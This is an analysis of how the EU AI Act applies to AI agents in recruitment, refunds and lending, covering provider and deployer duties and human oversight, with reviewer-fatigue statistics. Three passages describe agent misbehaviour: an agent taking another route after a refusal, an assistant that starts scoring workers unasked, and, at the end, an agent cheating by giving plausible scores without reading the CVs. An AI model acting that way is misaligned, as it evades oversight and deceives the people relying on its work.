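The Commission's recruitment examples do not include rejection letters. The closest example is a system that sends personalised emails to acknowledge applications, which is exempt because it has no influence on anyone's chances. The same reasoning should cover an agent that writes a rejection an employee has already decided on, but it would not cover an agent that decides whom to reject.

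Once the shop connects the four agents, they form a single high-risk system. The ranking agent's only source is the parsing agent's table, so if the parsing agent misreads a foreign forklift certificate, the applicant is ranked lower. The scheduling and letter-writing agents then act on the ranking before anyone has seriously reviewed it. Connecting the agents also creates a risk that none of them poses alone, because the ranking agent may learn which applicants asked for an interpreter if it can read the scheduling agent's records.

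The next table varies the workflow one feature at a time. The first four rows keep the ranking agent, and in the rest a recruiter reads the applications instead.

| What the shop changes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee must approve every shortlist | High-risk | The ranking still shapes the choice |
| The four agents come from four vendors | High-risk | The joint purpose is the same |
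| The ranking agent only sorts applicants into "high fit" and "low fit" | High-risk | A category is an evaluation too |
| A recruiter picks the candidates and types their names into a separate calendar product | Scheduling exempt, the rest high-risk | The calendar product is separable and feeds nothing back |
| The recruiter reads every application and decides | Exempt | The remaining agents file, schedule and write |
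| The parsing agent also adds a suitability score | High-risk | It now evaluates applicants |
| The parsing agent also checks licences in an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Exempt | It confirms a fact and leaves the follow-up to a person |
| The parsing agent also hides everyone whose licence it cannot confirm | Probably high-risk | It now filters applicants |
| The letter-writing agent also reads each CV and proposes whom to reject | High-risk | It recommends an outcome |

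The European Commission gives the example of a tool that searches job sites for candidates who match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience. It considers the tool high-risk because it filters and shortlists people, even though a person sets the criteria. An employer has a stronger case for the agent that hides applicants, because the licence is legally required and experience is only a preference. But the register may be out of date, and a hidden applicant cannot point that out.

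Replacing the ranking agent with a spreadsheet formula may not take the workflow out of the high-risk category. A formula that sorts applicants by years of experience is not an AI system, but the parsing agent that extracts those years from differently written CVs is, and its output now determines the ranking. Under paragraph 76, it would be hard to call that agent's work merely preparatory.

The shop might also add an agent that writes the job description. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications, the Commission considers writing the description a narrow procedural task. If the agent works out the necessary qualifications from a rough outline of the job, it is high-risk, because whoever sets the requirements influences who can succeed.

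### Coding, refund and loan agents

A coding agent that writes and tests software for the shop is not high-risk, since Annex III does not list programming. This remains true if the shop has it write a program that ranks applicants, although that program would itself be high-risk. The agent becomes high-risk if the vendor also sells it as a way to compare developers' productivity or to assign tasks based on each developer's past performance. Annex III lists both monitoring performance and allocating tasks by individual behaviour.

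An agent that handles a shop's refunds is not high-risk, even when it refuses a refund, because settling customer complaints is not a use listed in Annex III. The annex does mention resolving disputes out of court, but that appears to mean bodies that decide between two parties, and here the shop is one of the parties. The agent would be high-risk if it analysed callers' voices for anger. It would also be high-risk if it inferred customers' frustration from their keystrokes on the shop's website, because the European Commission treats the way a person types, though not the text itself, as biometric data.

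A loan agent that assesses whether private customers can repay is high-risk, because evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons is a listed use. It also profiles them, so no exemption is available. An agent that only checks whether an applicant has attached a payslip can be exempt on its own, but not when it feeds into the creditworthiness assessment. According to the Commission's draft, a system that assesses only companies from their accounts is not high-risk, even if the owner personally backs the loan. A system that assesses a sole trader is high-risk unless it uses only business data.

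Some lenders' agents will call an older statistical scorecard instead of assessing the applicant themselves. CADE reports that CDT Europe opposes suggestions to keep systems based on linear and logistic regression, two common scoring techniques, out of Annex III. Even if the Commission leaves them out, the agent that gathers the data, runs the scorecard and acts on the score is still an AI system used to assess credit. The shop's sales agent is not assessing credit if it passes every interested customer on to the partner lender. But it may well be if it guesses from past purchases who could afford a loan and offers the loan only to them.

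### Tasks that users set after release

All these answers depend on knowing what an agent will do before it goes into use. The provider has to classify it at that point, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that classification at market release cannot capture an agent whose users set its tasks later. Suppose the shop's office assistant spends January booking rooms, and in March a manager asks it to compare five employees for a promotion. The assistant is now doing something that Annex III lists, but nothing prompts anyone to classify it again, because nobody has installed new software or released a new version.

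Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider's basic task is to list all of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and that this matters more than classifying its architecture. They then match particular actions to the laws that those actions trigger.

For an agent with fixed tools, a deployer can settle most of the classification question with such an inventory. The refund agent reads orders, pays refunds up to a limit and writes to customers, and none of these actions is close to an Annex III use. The recruitment workflow's inventory would show that it takes in CVs and sends out invitations, however many agents handle the steps between. Nannini and colleagues' approach is less convincing for an assistant with a web browser, because the assistant's possible actions include nearly everything a person can do online. The approach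 also doesn't help with an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. They themselves conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

A deployer can keep its own, shorter inventory of what each agent may access, and update it whenever someone connects a new system. An assistant without access to personnel files or the job applications mailbox is much less likely to rank people. A manager can still paste staff appraisals into the chat window, which the inventory would not show, so the deployer also needs a rule against this that managers know about.

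## When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

An organisation that buys an agent is normally its deployer, and one that builds its own is also the provider. Under Article 25, the Act treats a buyer as the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the agent or its use enough. For the uses listed in Annex III, the article applies from 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 25* page shows the text as amended in July 2026. A deployer becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

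1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that nobody had classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

All of these apply only if the system is high-risk after the change. The online shop can put its logo on the refund agent and rewrite its instructions every week without triggering Article 25, as long as the agent only settles complaints.

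The rule on names can apply to a company that hasn't changed the software. The shop becomes the provider if it buys a recruitment agent and offers it to its franchisees under the shop's own brand. Calling the agent Sophie probably doesn't count, because Sophie is neither the shop's name nor its trademark. A careers page with the shop's logo is harder to judge, since the logo may only identify the employer. The rule applies "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the duties differently, so the vendor can agree to keep doing the provider's work. It is unclear whether such a contract also binds the authorities, so naming the vendor on the careers page is an easy precaution.

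### What the new provider owes, and who must help

The new provider takes on all the provider's duties for high-risk systems, and it keeps the deployer's duties if it uses the system itself. Its main tasks are to:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life
- ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure, keeps logs and allows human oversight
- write the technical documentation and the instructions for use
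- run a quality management system
- carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and register the system in the EU database
- monitor the system after release and report serious incidents

In every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider does the conformity assessment without an outside body. The assessment is still a lot of work for a deployer that has taken on the provider's duties, because it has to document how another company built the product.

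The original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", the one the shop has changed, but it remains responsible for the copies it sells to others. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendment (on EUR-Lex), this includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

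The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense only when the customer changes the system's purpose, because a vendor of a recruitment agent, for example, is already selling a high-risk system. Read literally, the exception also cancels the sentence that releases the original provider from its role, so a vendor that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider alongside the customer who ignored the ban. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that, since the exception goes on to mention only cooperation and documentation.

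### General-purpose agents

When an assistant can do almost any office task, who counts as the provider depends largely on how the vendor describes it. The table assumes that the shop uses such an assistant to rank job applicants.

| How the vendor presents the assistant | Provider of the high-risk system | The shop's role |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends it for hiring | Vendor | Deployer |
| Sells it for "any office task" without consistent limits | Vendor, under the Commission's draft classification guidelines | Deployer |
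| Excludes hiring in its terms but demonstrates it in a sales video | Vendor, under the same draft | Deployer |
| Clearly excludes hiring in all its materials | Shop | Provider and deployer |

The shop should not rely heavily on being only a deployer of an assistant sold for "any office task". A vendor that doesn't consider its product high-risk has probably not done a conformity assessment or written the instructions the shop would have to follow. A court could also disagree with the draft guidelines and decide that hiring was never part of the assistant's purpose. The shop would then become the provider by adding that purpose. Before using any assistant for hiring, the shop should ask the vendor for proof that it has assessed the product for that use.

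If the vendor has clearly excluded use in hiring, the shop has all the provider's duties and the vendor may refuse to help. Few shops could document a system without that help, so it makes more sense to buy a product intended for recruitment.

Article 25 expressly names deployers among those who can change a system's intended purpose, even though the Act defines that purpose by what the provider specifies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs and receives a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider because it has changed the purpose, even if the underlying system is technically the same.

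Schnurr finds other cases less clear. Personnel staff may rank candidates themselves but use an AI assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Lecturers may use one to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers by hand. Treating such uses as enough to make a deployer a provider would reclassify a great many ordinary deployers.

Article 25 does not expressly distinguish occasional misuse from an established practice, but drawing that distinction would be reasonable. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as a separate category, so not every use outside the intended purpose can make someone a provider. On this approach, a manager who pastes five CVs into the assistant against company rules has misused it, while a personnel department that does this for every vacancy has given it a new purpose.

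An agent may also start doing high-risk work that nobody asked for. Suppose a manager tells the office assistant to reduce overtime in the warehouse. The assistant reads the shift records, scores workers for reliability and drafts a rota that gives the best shifts to those with high scores. Annex III lists allocating tasks based on individual behaviour as a high-risk use. Schnurr considers the change-of-purpose rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

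CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that agents shift much of the risk to deployment choices. This supports holding the shop responsible, since it gave the assistant access to the shift records. But an instruction about overtime is hard to call a change of purpose. The case against the shop becomes much stronger once a manager sees how the assistant made the rota and keeps using it.

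### Prompts, tools, files and models

Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system after its release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed.

Whether a deployer takes on the provider's duties therefore depends heavily on what the vendor's initial assessment covers. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A vendor that has assessed its recruitment agent for many kinds of jobs and three different language models leaves its customers more freedom to change the agent than one that has assessed a single configuration. A buyer should ask for a list of the changes the assessment covers.

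The next table shows the fairly clear cases. In every row but the last, the shop has bought a high-risk agent that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs.

| Change | Does the shop become the provider? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop enters a job description in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, as the manual explains | No | The vendor planned for this |
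| The shop connects a calendar from the vendor's list of supported tools | No | The vendor planned for this, and the purpose is the same |
| The vendor replaces the language model | No | The vendor made the change and must decide whether it needs a new assessment |
| The shop gives the agent personnel files and has it recommend employees for promotion | Yes, unless the vendor assessed this use | The purpose has changed |
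| The shop fine-tunes the model on its past hiring decisions, which the vendor's assessment does not cover | Almost certainly | The unplanned training can change the agent's accuracy and bias |
| The shop writes a system prompt that makes an office assistant rank applicants, though its vendor clearly excludes hiring | Yes | The assistant becomes high-risk through a change of purpose, so Article 3(23) is not needed |

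The promotion case comes from Schnurr, who describes a retailer that adds performance reviews, attendance data and a feature for analysing candidates' videos to a recruitment system. An office assistant that reads personnel files to answer questions about leave has not acquired a high-risk purpose, because access to those files is not enough on its own.

Other changes are harder to classify. Schnurr describes a personnel department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. The vendor presumably expected customers to use the menu, but it may not have tested every combination. It could avoid this uncertainty by limiting the settings to the range it has assessed. Similarly, if the vendor offers a menu of language models and has assessed every one, choosing another model from the menu is a planned change, but connecting one from elsewhere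 is not.

Adding a tool that isn't on the vendor's list can be a minor or a substantial change. According to Schnurr's summary of the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and requires new protective measures. A tool that looks up the warehouse's address for interview invitations meets none of these conditions, but a web search that brings applicants' social media posts into the ranking probably meets them all.

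The definition is less clear about gradual extensions. An employer might use the agent for every vacancy when the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs, or retrain it each year on the latest applications. Schnurr considers a move from one Annex III use to another substantial, but finds an extension within the same use ambiguous. Retraining on similar data can change the agent's accuracy for different demographic groups, even though it may look like maintenance.

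A change to one system can also affect others. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system's vendor never tested it with the recalibrated scores, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed that system. The four-agent recruitment workflow has the same weakness, because a routine update to the parsing agent can change the ranking.

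An agent that accumulates memory is the least clear case. Suppose the recruitment agent notes after each round whom the recruiters rejected, and gradually ranks people with career breaks lower. Under Article 43(4), changes in a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. If the vendor planned for the notes and limited their effect, the agent is still covered by its assessment. If it did not, the change may well affect compliance, but it is odd to say that the shop "made" a modification by using the product normally. The vendor should usually remain responsible because it designed the memory. The shop's position is weaker if it switched on a memory function that the vendor had told customers to leave off.

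### Fine-tuning and the provider of a model

Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose model, under a separate test. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

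A deployer will rarely come close to the lower threshold. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on five thousand old applications, which contain about ten million words and word fragments. Each word or fragment requires roughly six operations per parameter, so one pass takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, some eight thousand times less than the threshold. Nannini and colleagues note that critics find the one-third rule both too broad and too narrow, and that it does not bind the courts. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, even a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, such as adding its new data sources to the model's documentation.

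The same small training run can still be a substantial modification of the recruitment agent, because the definition in Article 3(23) depends on the run's effect on the system, not on the amount of computing used. Staying far below the model threshold therefore does not show that a company is still only a deployer.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for example if the recruitment agent begins to penalise career breaks. They see the question as where anticipated adaptation ends and substantial modification begins.

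Their conclusion follows if "untraceable" means that the provider can't tell whether or how far the behaviour has changed. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life. A provider that can't detect or measure changes has no basis for claiming that the system still meets the requirements, or that the changes are among those it planned for.

But the conclusion doesn't follow if the provider can detect a change without explaining it. The vendor could give the agent the same five hundred invented applications every week and compare the rankings. If career breaks began to count against applicants, the vendor could stop the agent or restore an earlier version without knowing which note caused the problem. The accuracy and robustness requirements concern the system's performance, which a provider can measure without tracing each cause.

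Much of the drift in an agent's behaviour can be traced. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so changes in behaviour tend to come from the agent's stored notes, a new model version, different documents or different results from its tools. The vendor can record most of these. This is harder if the model's developer changes the model without notice, or if the agent relies on the open web. Repeated tests can also miss errors that occur only in long and unusual tasks. The argument therefore rules out a high-risk agent that learns, unless its provider controls versions, records the agent's memory and repeats its tests.

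### The problem of many hands

An agent's behaviour may depend on a model developer, a cloud company, the agent's vendor, several tool suppliers and the deployer. Ethicists call it the problem of many hands when so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The related criticism of the Act is that it spreads responsibility across companies that lack the information to bear it.

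*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser agent that combines separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk evaluation. Each may run on its own model, and their interaction can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. A company that rents a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer, so it can't simply ask the developer for test results.

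Article 25 addresses part of the criticism by making one company responsible for the whole high-risk system. That company cannot excuse a failure by pointing to its suppliers. In return, Article 25(4) requires the company and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page, is that suppliers of tools, services and components play an important role in the value chain. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, except those that supply general-purpose models.

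Lawmakers strengthened these rules in 2026. In March, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches, according to *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The final amendment added AI models to the supplies that Article 25(4) covers and allowed fines for breaches of both the hand-over and the contract rules. This gives a small company a better argument when a large model developer refuses to negotiate.

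The contract rule works best with a fixed set of suppliers. Schnurr points out that an agent may call a search engine or another web service while running, and that the service's operator may not know it is supplying a high-risk system. A written agreement is then hard to obtain. The open-source exemption doesn't solve this problem, because most free web services are not open source. A provider can restrict a high-risk agent to tools whose suppliers have signed an agreement. This makes the agent less flexible, but an agent that ranks warehouse applicants is unlikely to need unrestricted web access.

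Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original vendor, so the vendor may not know that its customer has become a provider and needs its help. It is also unclear whether a vendor that has excluded high-risk uses, and so owes no cooperation under Article 25(2), must still sign a supplier agreement under Article 25(4). An organisation that remains a deployer can't invoke Article 25(4), because the agreement exists to help the provider. It has to secure the information it needs in its purchase contract.

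### The guidelines the Commission promised

The Commission has yet to answer many of these questions. The Act requires it to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but sets no deadline for either (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported in December 2025 that the AI Office would develop guidance on value-chain responsibilities during 2026. The Commission's notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists that guidance and separate guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026 described the Article 25 guidelines as still in preparation. The Commission appears to have published neither set by early December 2026.

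Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial. Existing guidance on medical device software does this with examples and a flowchart. He also wants routine updates exempted from the rule so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE's corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the project, and technology companies would benefit from a lenient threshold. But Schnurr also suggests a safeguard they may like less, which is to check periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would suit agents well, because a shop might add a tool in January, extend the prompt in March and switch on memory in June without any single change looking substantial.

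## From December 2027: supervising a high-risk agent

Article 26 sets out the day-to-day duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk agent without becoming its provider. For Annex III uses such as recruitment, these duties start on 2 December 2027. The first five paragraphs, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, say that the deployer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, take care over the input data, monitor the system, and react when something goes wrong.

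Suppose the online shop needs several hundred temporary warehouse workers before Christmas and buys an AI agent to recruit them. The agent reads each application, scores the applicant against the job requirements, and sends either an interview invitation or a rejection.

### The provider builds the controls and the deployer staffs them

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a button that stops the recruitment agent and specify that the deployer must have a recruiter read every rejection.

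According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of their own automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

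Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike the softened Article 4, it requires competence outright. At the shop, a competent overseer knows what the warehouse jobs require and which mistakes the agent tends to make. She has authority if she can reverse a rejection without asking the head of personnel. Support includes time, so a recruiter who must review the agent's work on top of a full workload lacks support.

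The wording of Article 26 suggests that deployers must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Article 26(1) requires them to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, and under Article 13 those instructions must describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes sense only if they have to implement those measures. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers have no such duty, and read Article 26 as requiring little more than passive observation, suspension in case of risk, and competent staff.

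The criticism is more convincing when the instructions are vague. If the vendor writes only that a qualified person should supervise the agent, the shop can comply by doing very little.

### Instructions and input data

The instructions largely determine how many people the shop will need, so it should read them before it signs the contract. A vendor that leaves most of the oversight to its customers may offer a lower price, but the customers must then pay the recruiters who do it. Some instructions may also be impossible to follow, for example if they require careful review of every output from an agent that produces ten thousand a day.

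Deployers have to enforce the instructions as well as circulate them. If the vendor has assessed the agent only for warehouse jobs and without web access, the shop should block web access and stop other departments from using the agent for office jobs. Vendors update agents often, so someone also has to check whether the instructions have changed.

Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The Act's definition of input data includes data that a system acquires itself, so the duty can cover what an agent retrieves with its tools. The shop controls the job description and the databases it connects, but not what applicants write in their CVs. The shop would probably breach the duty if it told the agent to look for people who match a profile of "successful workers" based on last year's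 staff, nearly all of them men under thirty.

Web search is a harder case. The shop does not control what the pages contain, but it decides whether the agent may search the web. It is safer to assume that this counts as control.

### Monitoring, suspension and incident reports

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions for use. The deployer's further obligations depend on what it finds.

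| What the deployer finds | Whom it informs | Whether it must stop using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's own monitoring, such as a recurring minor error | The provider | No |
| Reason to believe that the agent, used according to the instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay | Yes |
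| A serious incident | Immediately, first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities | Article 26 has no separate rule, but an incident will usually be a reason to suspect a risk |

Every recruitment tool carries some risk of unfair treatment, and one badly scored CV does not oblige the shop to suspend the agent. The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product law, which refers to a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The duty applies as soon as the deployer has "reason to consider" that such a risk may exist, even without proof.

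A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. For office agents, the last of these is the most likely.

Suppose in the second week a recruiter notices that the agent has rejected all 31 applicants with forklift licences from other member states, although the licences are valid. The shop then has at least a reason to suspect a risk, so it must stop using the agent and inform the vendor and the authority. If the rejections amount to unlawful discrimination against workers from other EU countries, this is probably also a serious incident. The shop should then phone the vendor first and notify the authority immediately afterwards, without waiting for the vendor to finish investigating.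 It should also reopen the 31 applications.

If the shop can't reach the vendor, it has to report the incident as a provider would under Article 73. The report is due within 15 days of the shop learning of the incident, within 10 days for a death, and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It is due sooner if the link between the agent and the incident is clear.

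Suspending an agent takes some preparation. When the recruiter stops it, ninety rejection letters may be waiting in the outbox and forty interviews may be in the calendar. The shop needs to know in advance whether the stop control also keeps the letters from being sent, and who will handle new applications the next morning.

Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

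### Three ways to supervise an agent

Article 14 requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. For other high-risk agents, the provider and deployer can choose whether a person approves every action, approves only consequential ones, or monitors the agent with the power to stop it.

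| Ability under Article 14 | Approving every action | Approving consequential actions | Monitoring with power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the agent | In part: the overseer sees each step but can miss a pattern across hundreds | In part: routine steps need a separate display | Yes, if the display shows patterns and someone watches it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Poorly: approving becomes a habit | Better, if requests are rare | Poorly, if the agent seldom fails and the overseer stops looking |
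| Interpret the output | Only if the request explains the action | Only if the request explains the action | Only if the display explains the results |
| Disregard, override or reverse | Yes, before anything happens | Yes for the chosen actions, otherwise only afterwards | Only afterwards, and only if the action is reversible |
| Intervene or stop | Yes, between steps | Needs a separate stop control | Yes, if the control works fast enough |

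None of these methods secures all five abilities alone, so a provider will usually have to combine them. Even an agent that asks before every action needs a display of overall results, because the recruiter would notice the problem with foreign licences only by comparing many cases.

Refusing a single action also gives only weak control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If a recruiter refuses to let the agent look up an applicant's social media profile, the agent may search for the applicant's name instead and find the same posts. The refusal has to cover the purpose of the action, which is easier to set in the agent's permissions than in a pop-up window.

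Some products let a person do more than approve or reject a proposed action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can either confirm the action or take back control to change its details and add context. Taking back control would let a recruiter correct the agent's misreading of a licence and have it score the applicant again.

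### Reviewing 400 applicants a day

Suppose the agent assesses 400 applicants a day and a recruiter spends two minutes reviewing each assessment. The reviews take 13 hours and 20 minutes a day. If each person reviews for at most four hours a day to stay alert, the shop needs four people. At a labour cost of €30 an hour, the reviews cost €400 a day.

If the shop cut each review to 20 seconds, the total would fall to 8,000 seconds, about 2 hours and 13 minutes, which one recruiter could manage in a morning for €67. But at an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, she could read only 80 words per review. That is enough for the agent's score and a sentence or two of explanation, but not the CV. She would have no independent basis for disagreeing with the agent, so her approval would be a formality. Even in two minutes she could read only about 480 words, fewer than many CVs contain.

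Limiting approval to consequential actions saves less review time for the recruitment agent than for, say, a refund agent, which handles many small claims and only a few large ones. Nearly everything the recruitment agent decides has consequences for somebody. If it rejects 300 of the 400 applicants, reviewing only the rejections still takes ten hours.

A third option is to review the sixty applicants closest to the cut-off and a random forty of the rest, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each. If the agent has misjudged 5% of the rest, the random forty have an 87% chance of including at least one misjudged applicant. If it has misjudged 1%, the chance is only 33%, so a rare fault may go unnoticed for days. The shop could hold all rejections for two days so that the recruiter can still correct earlier decisions when she finds a fault.

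Article 14 may allow such sampling, but data protection law could still prevent it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An applicant rejected without human review could invoke that rule. The shop should therefore plan for the longer review of rejections unless it has a legal basis for automated decisions.

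### How well people review agents

Published evidence on reviewing agents comes mostly from programming, where agents have asked for permission to run commands for several years. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the company's coding agent. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

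A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each applicant reaches her fiftieth request in 17 minutes.

Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, which now uses an automated check instead of most permission requests. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less at stake than a recruiter would, since they were not working on their own projects, but a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than an unfair score. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to recruitment, but there is little reason to expect recruiters to avoid the decline over a session.

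Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single step. The shop could therefore have a recruiter approve the agent's criteria and weightings each morning before it scores anyone.

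Many users stop reviewing altogether. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave users too little information to judge it, for example because it showed a command but not its effects.

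Asking a human reviewer to approve fewer actions may make oversight safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. By this argument, the safest share of actions to send for review is below 100%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that fewer approval requests are not enough. In its experiment, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money,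 sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. But the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group asked to approve everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

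Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, which could explain why approving everything did comparatively well. The experiment also tested ordinary users, whereas Article 26 requires trained overseers. The experiment's practical lesson for the shop is to decide as much as possible beforehand. If the agent must never search social media, the shop should block the search rather than leave the decision to a recruiter reviewing her two-hundredth applicant.

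An automated reviewer can't replace the recruiter, because Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons. To handle the volume, the shop may use a second AI system to pick out the cases that need attention, provided that a person then examines them and can also look at the rest.

### What vendors disclose about control and safety

A deployer can use only the controls that its vendor has built. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, including 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They also asked the developers for corrections.

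Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none even though they act autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. If the shop ran its refund and recruitment agents on one of these platforms, stopping one would stop both.

Information for monitoring was also patchy. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions, while 12 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23.

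The researchers did not test the products, and a missing document does not prove that a feature is missing. The index is also a year old and covers general-purpose products, whose vendors mostly have no duties under Article 14. From December 2027, a vendor that sells an agent for recruitment will have to supply instructions and means of oversight. The findings still give buyers a reason to ask for a demonstration of the stop control, ideally while the agent is halfway through a batch of letters.

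Deployers do not always use the information they get. Only 20% of the developers studied in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. Deployers of high-risk agents will have to keep logs, and they will also need someone to read them.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An overseer has to watch for cheating as well as honest mistakes. AI agents sometimes cheat by meeting the test for success without doing the task, or by doing it in a way that defeats its purpose. If the shop measures its recruitment agent by how many applications it finishes before five o'clock, the agent might give the last fifty plausible scores and explanations without opening the attachments.

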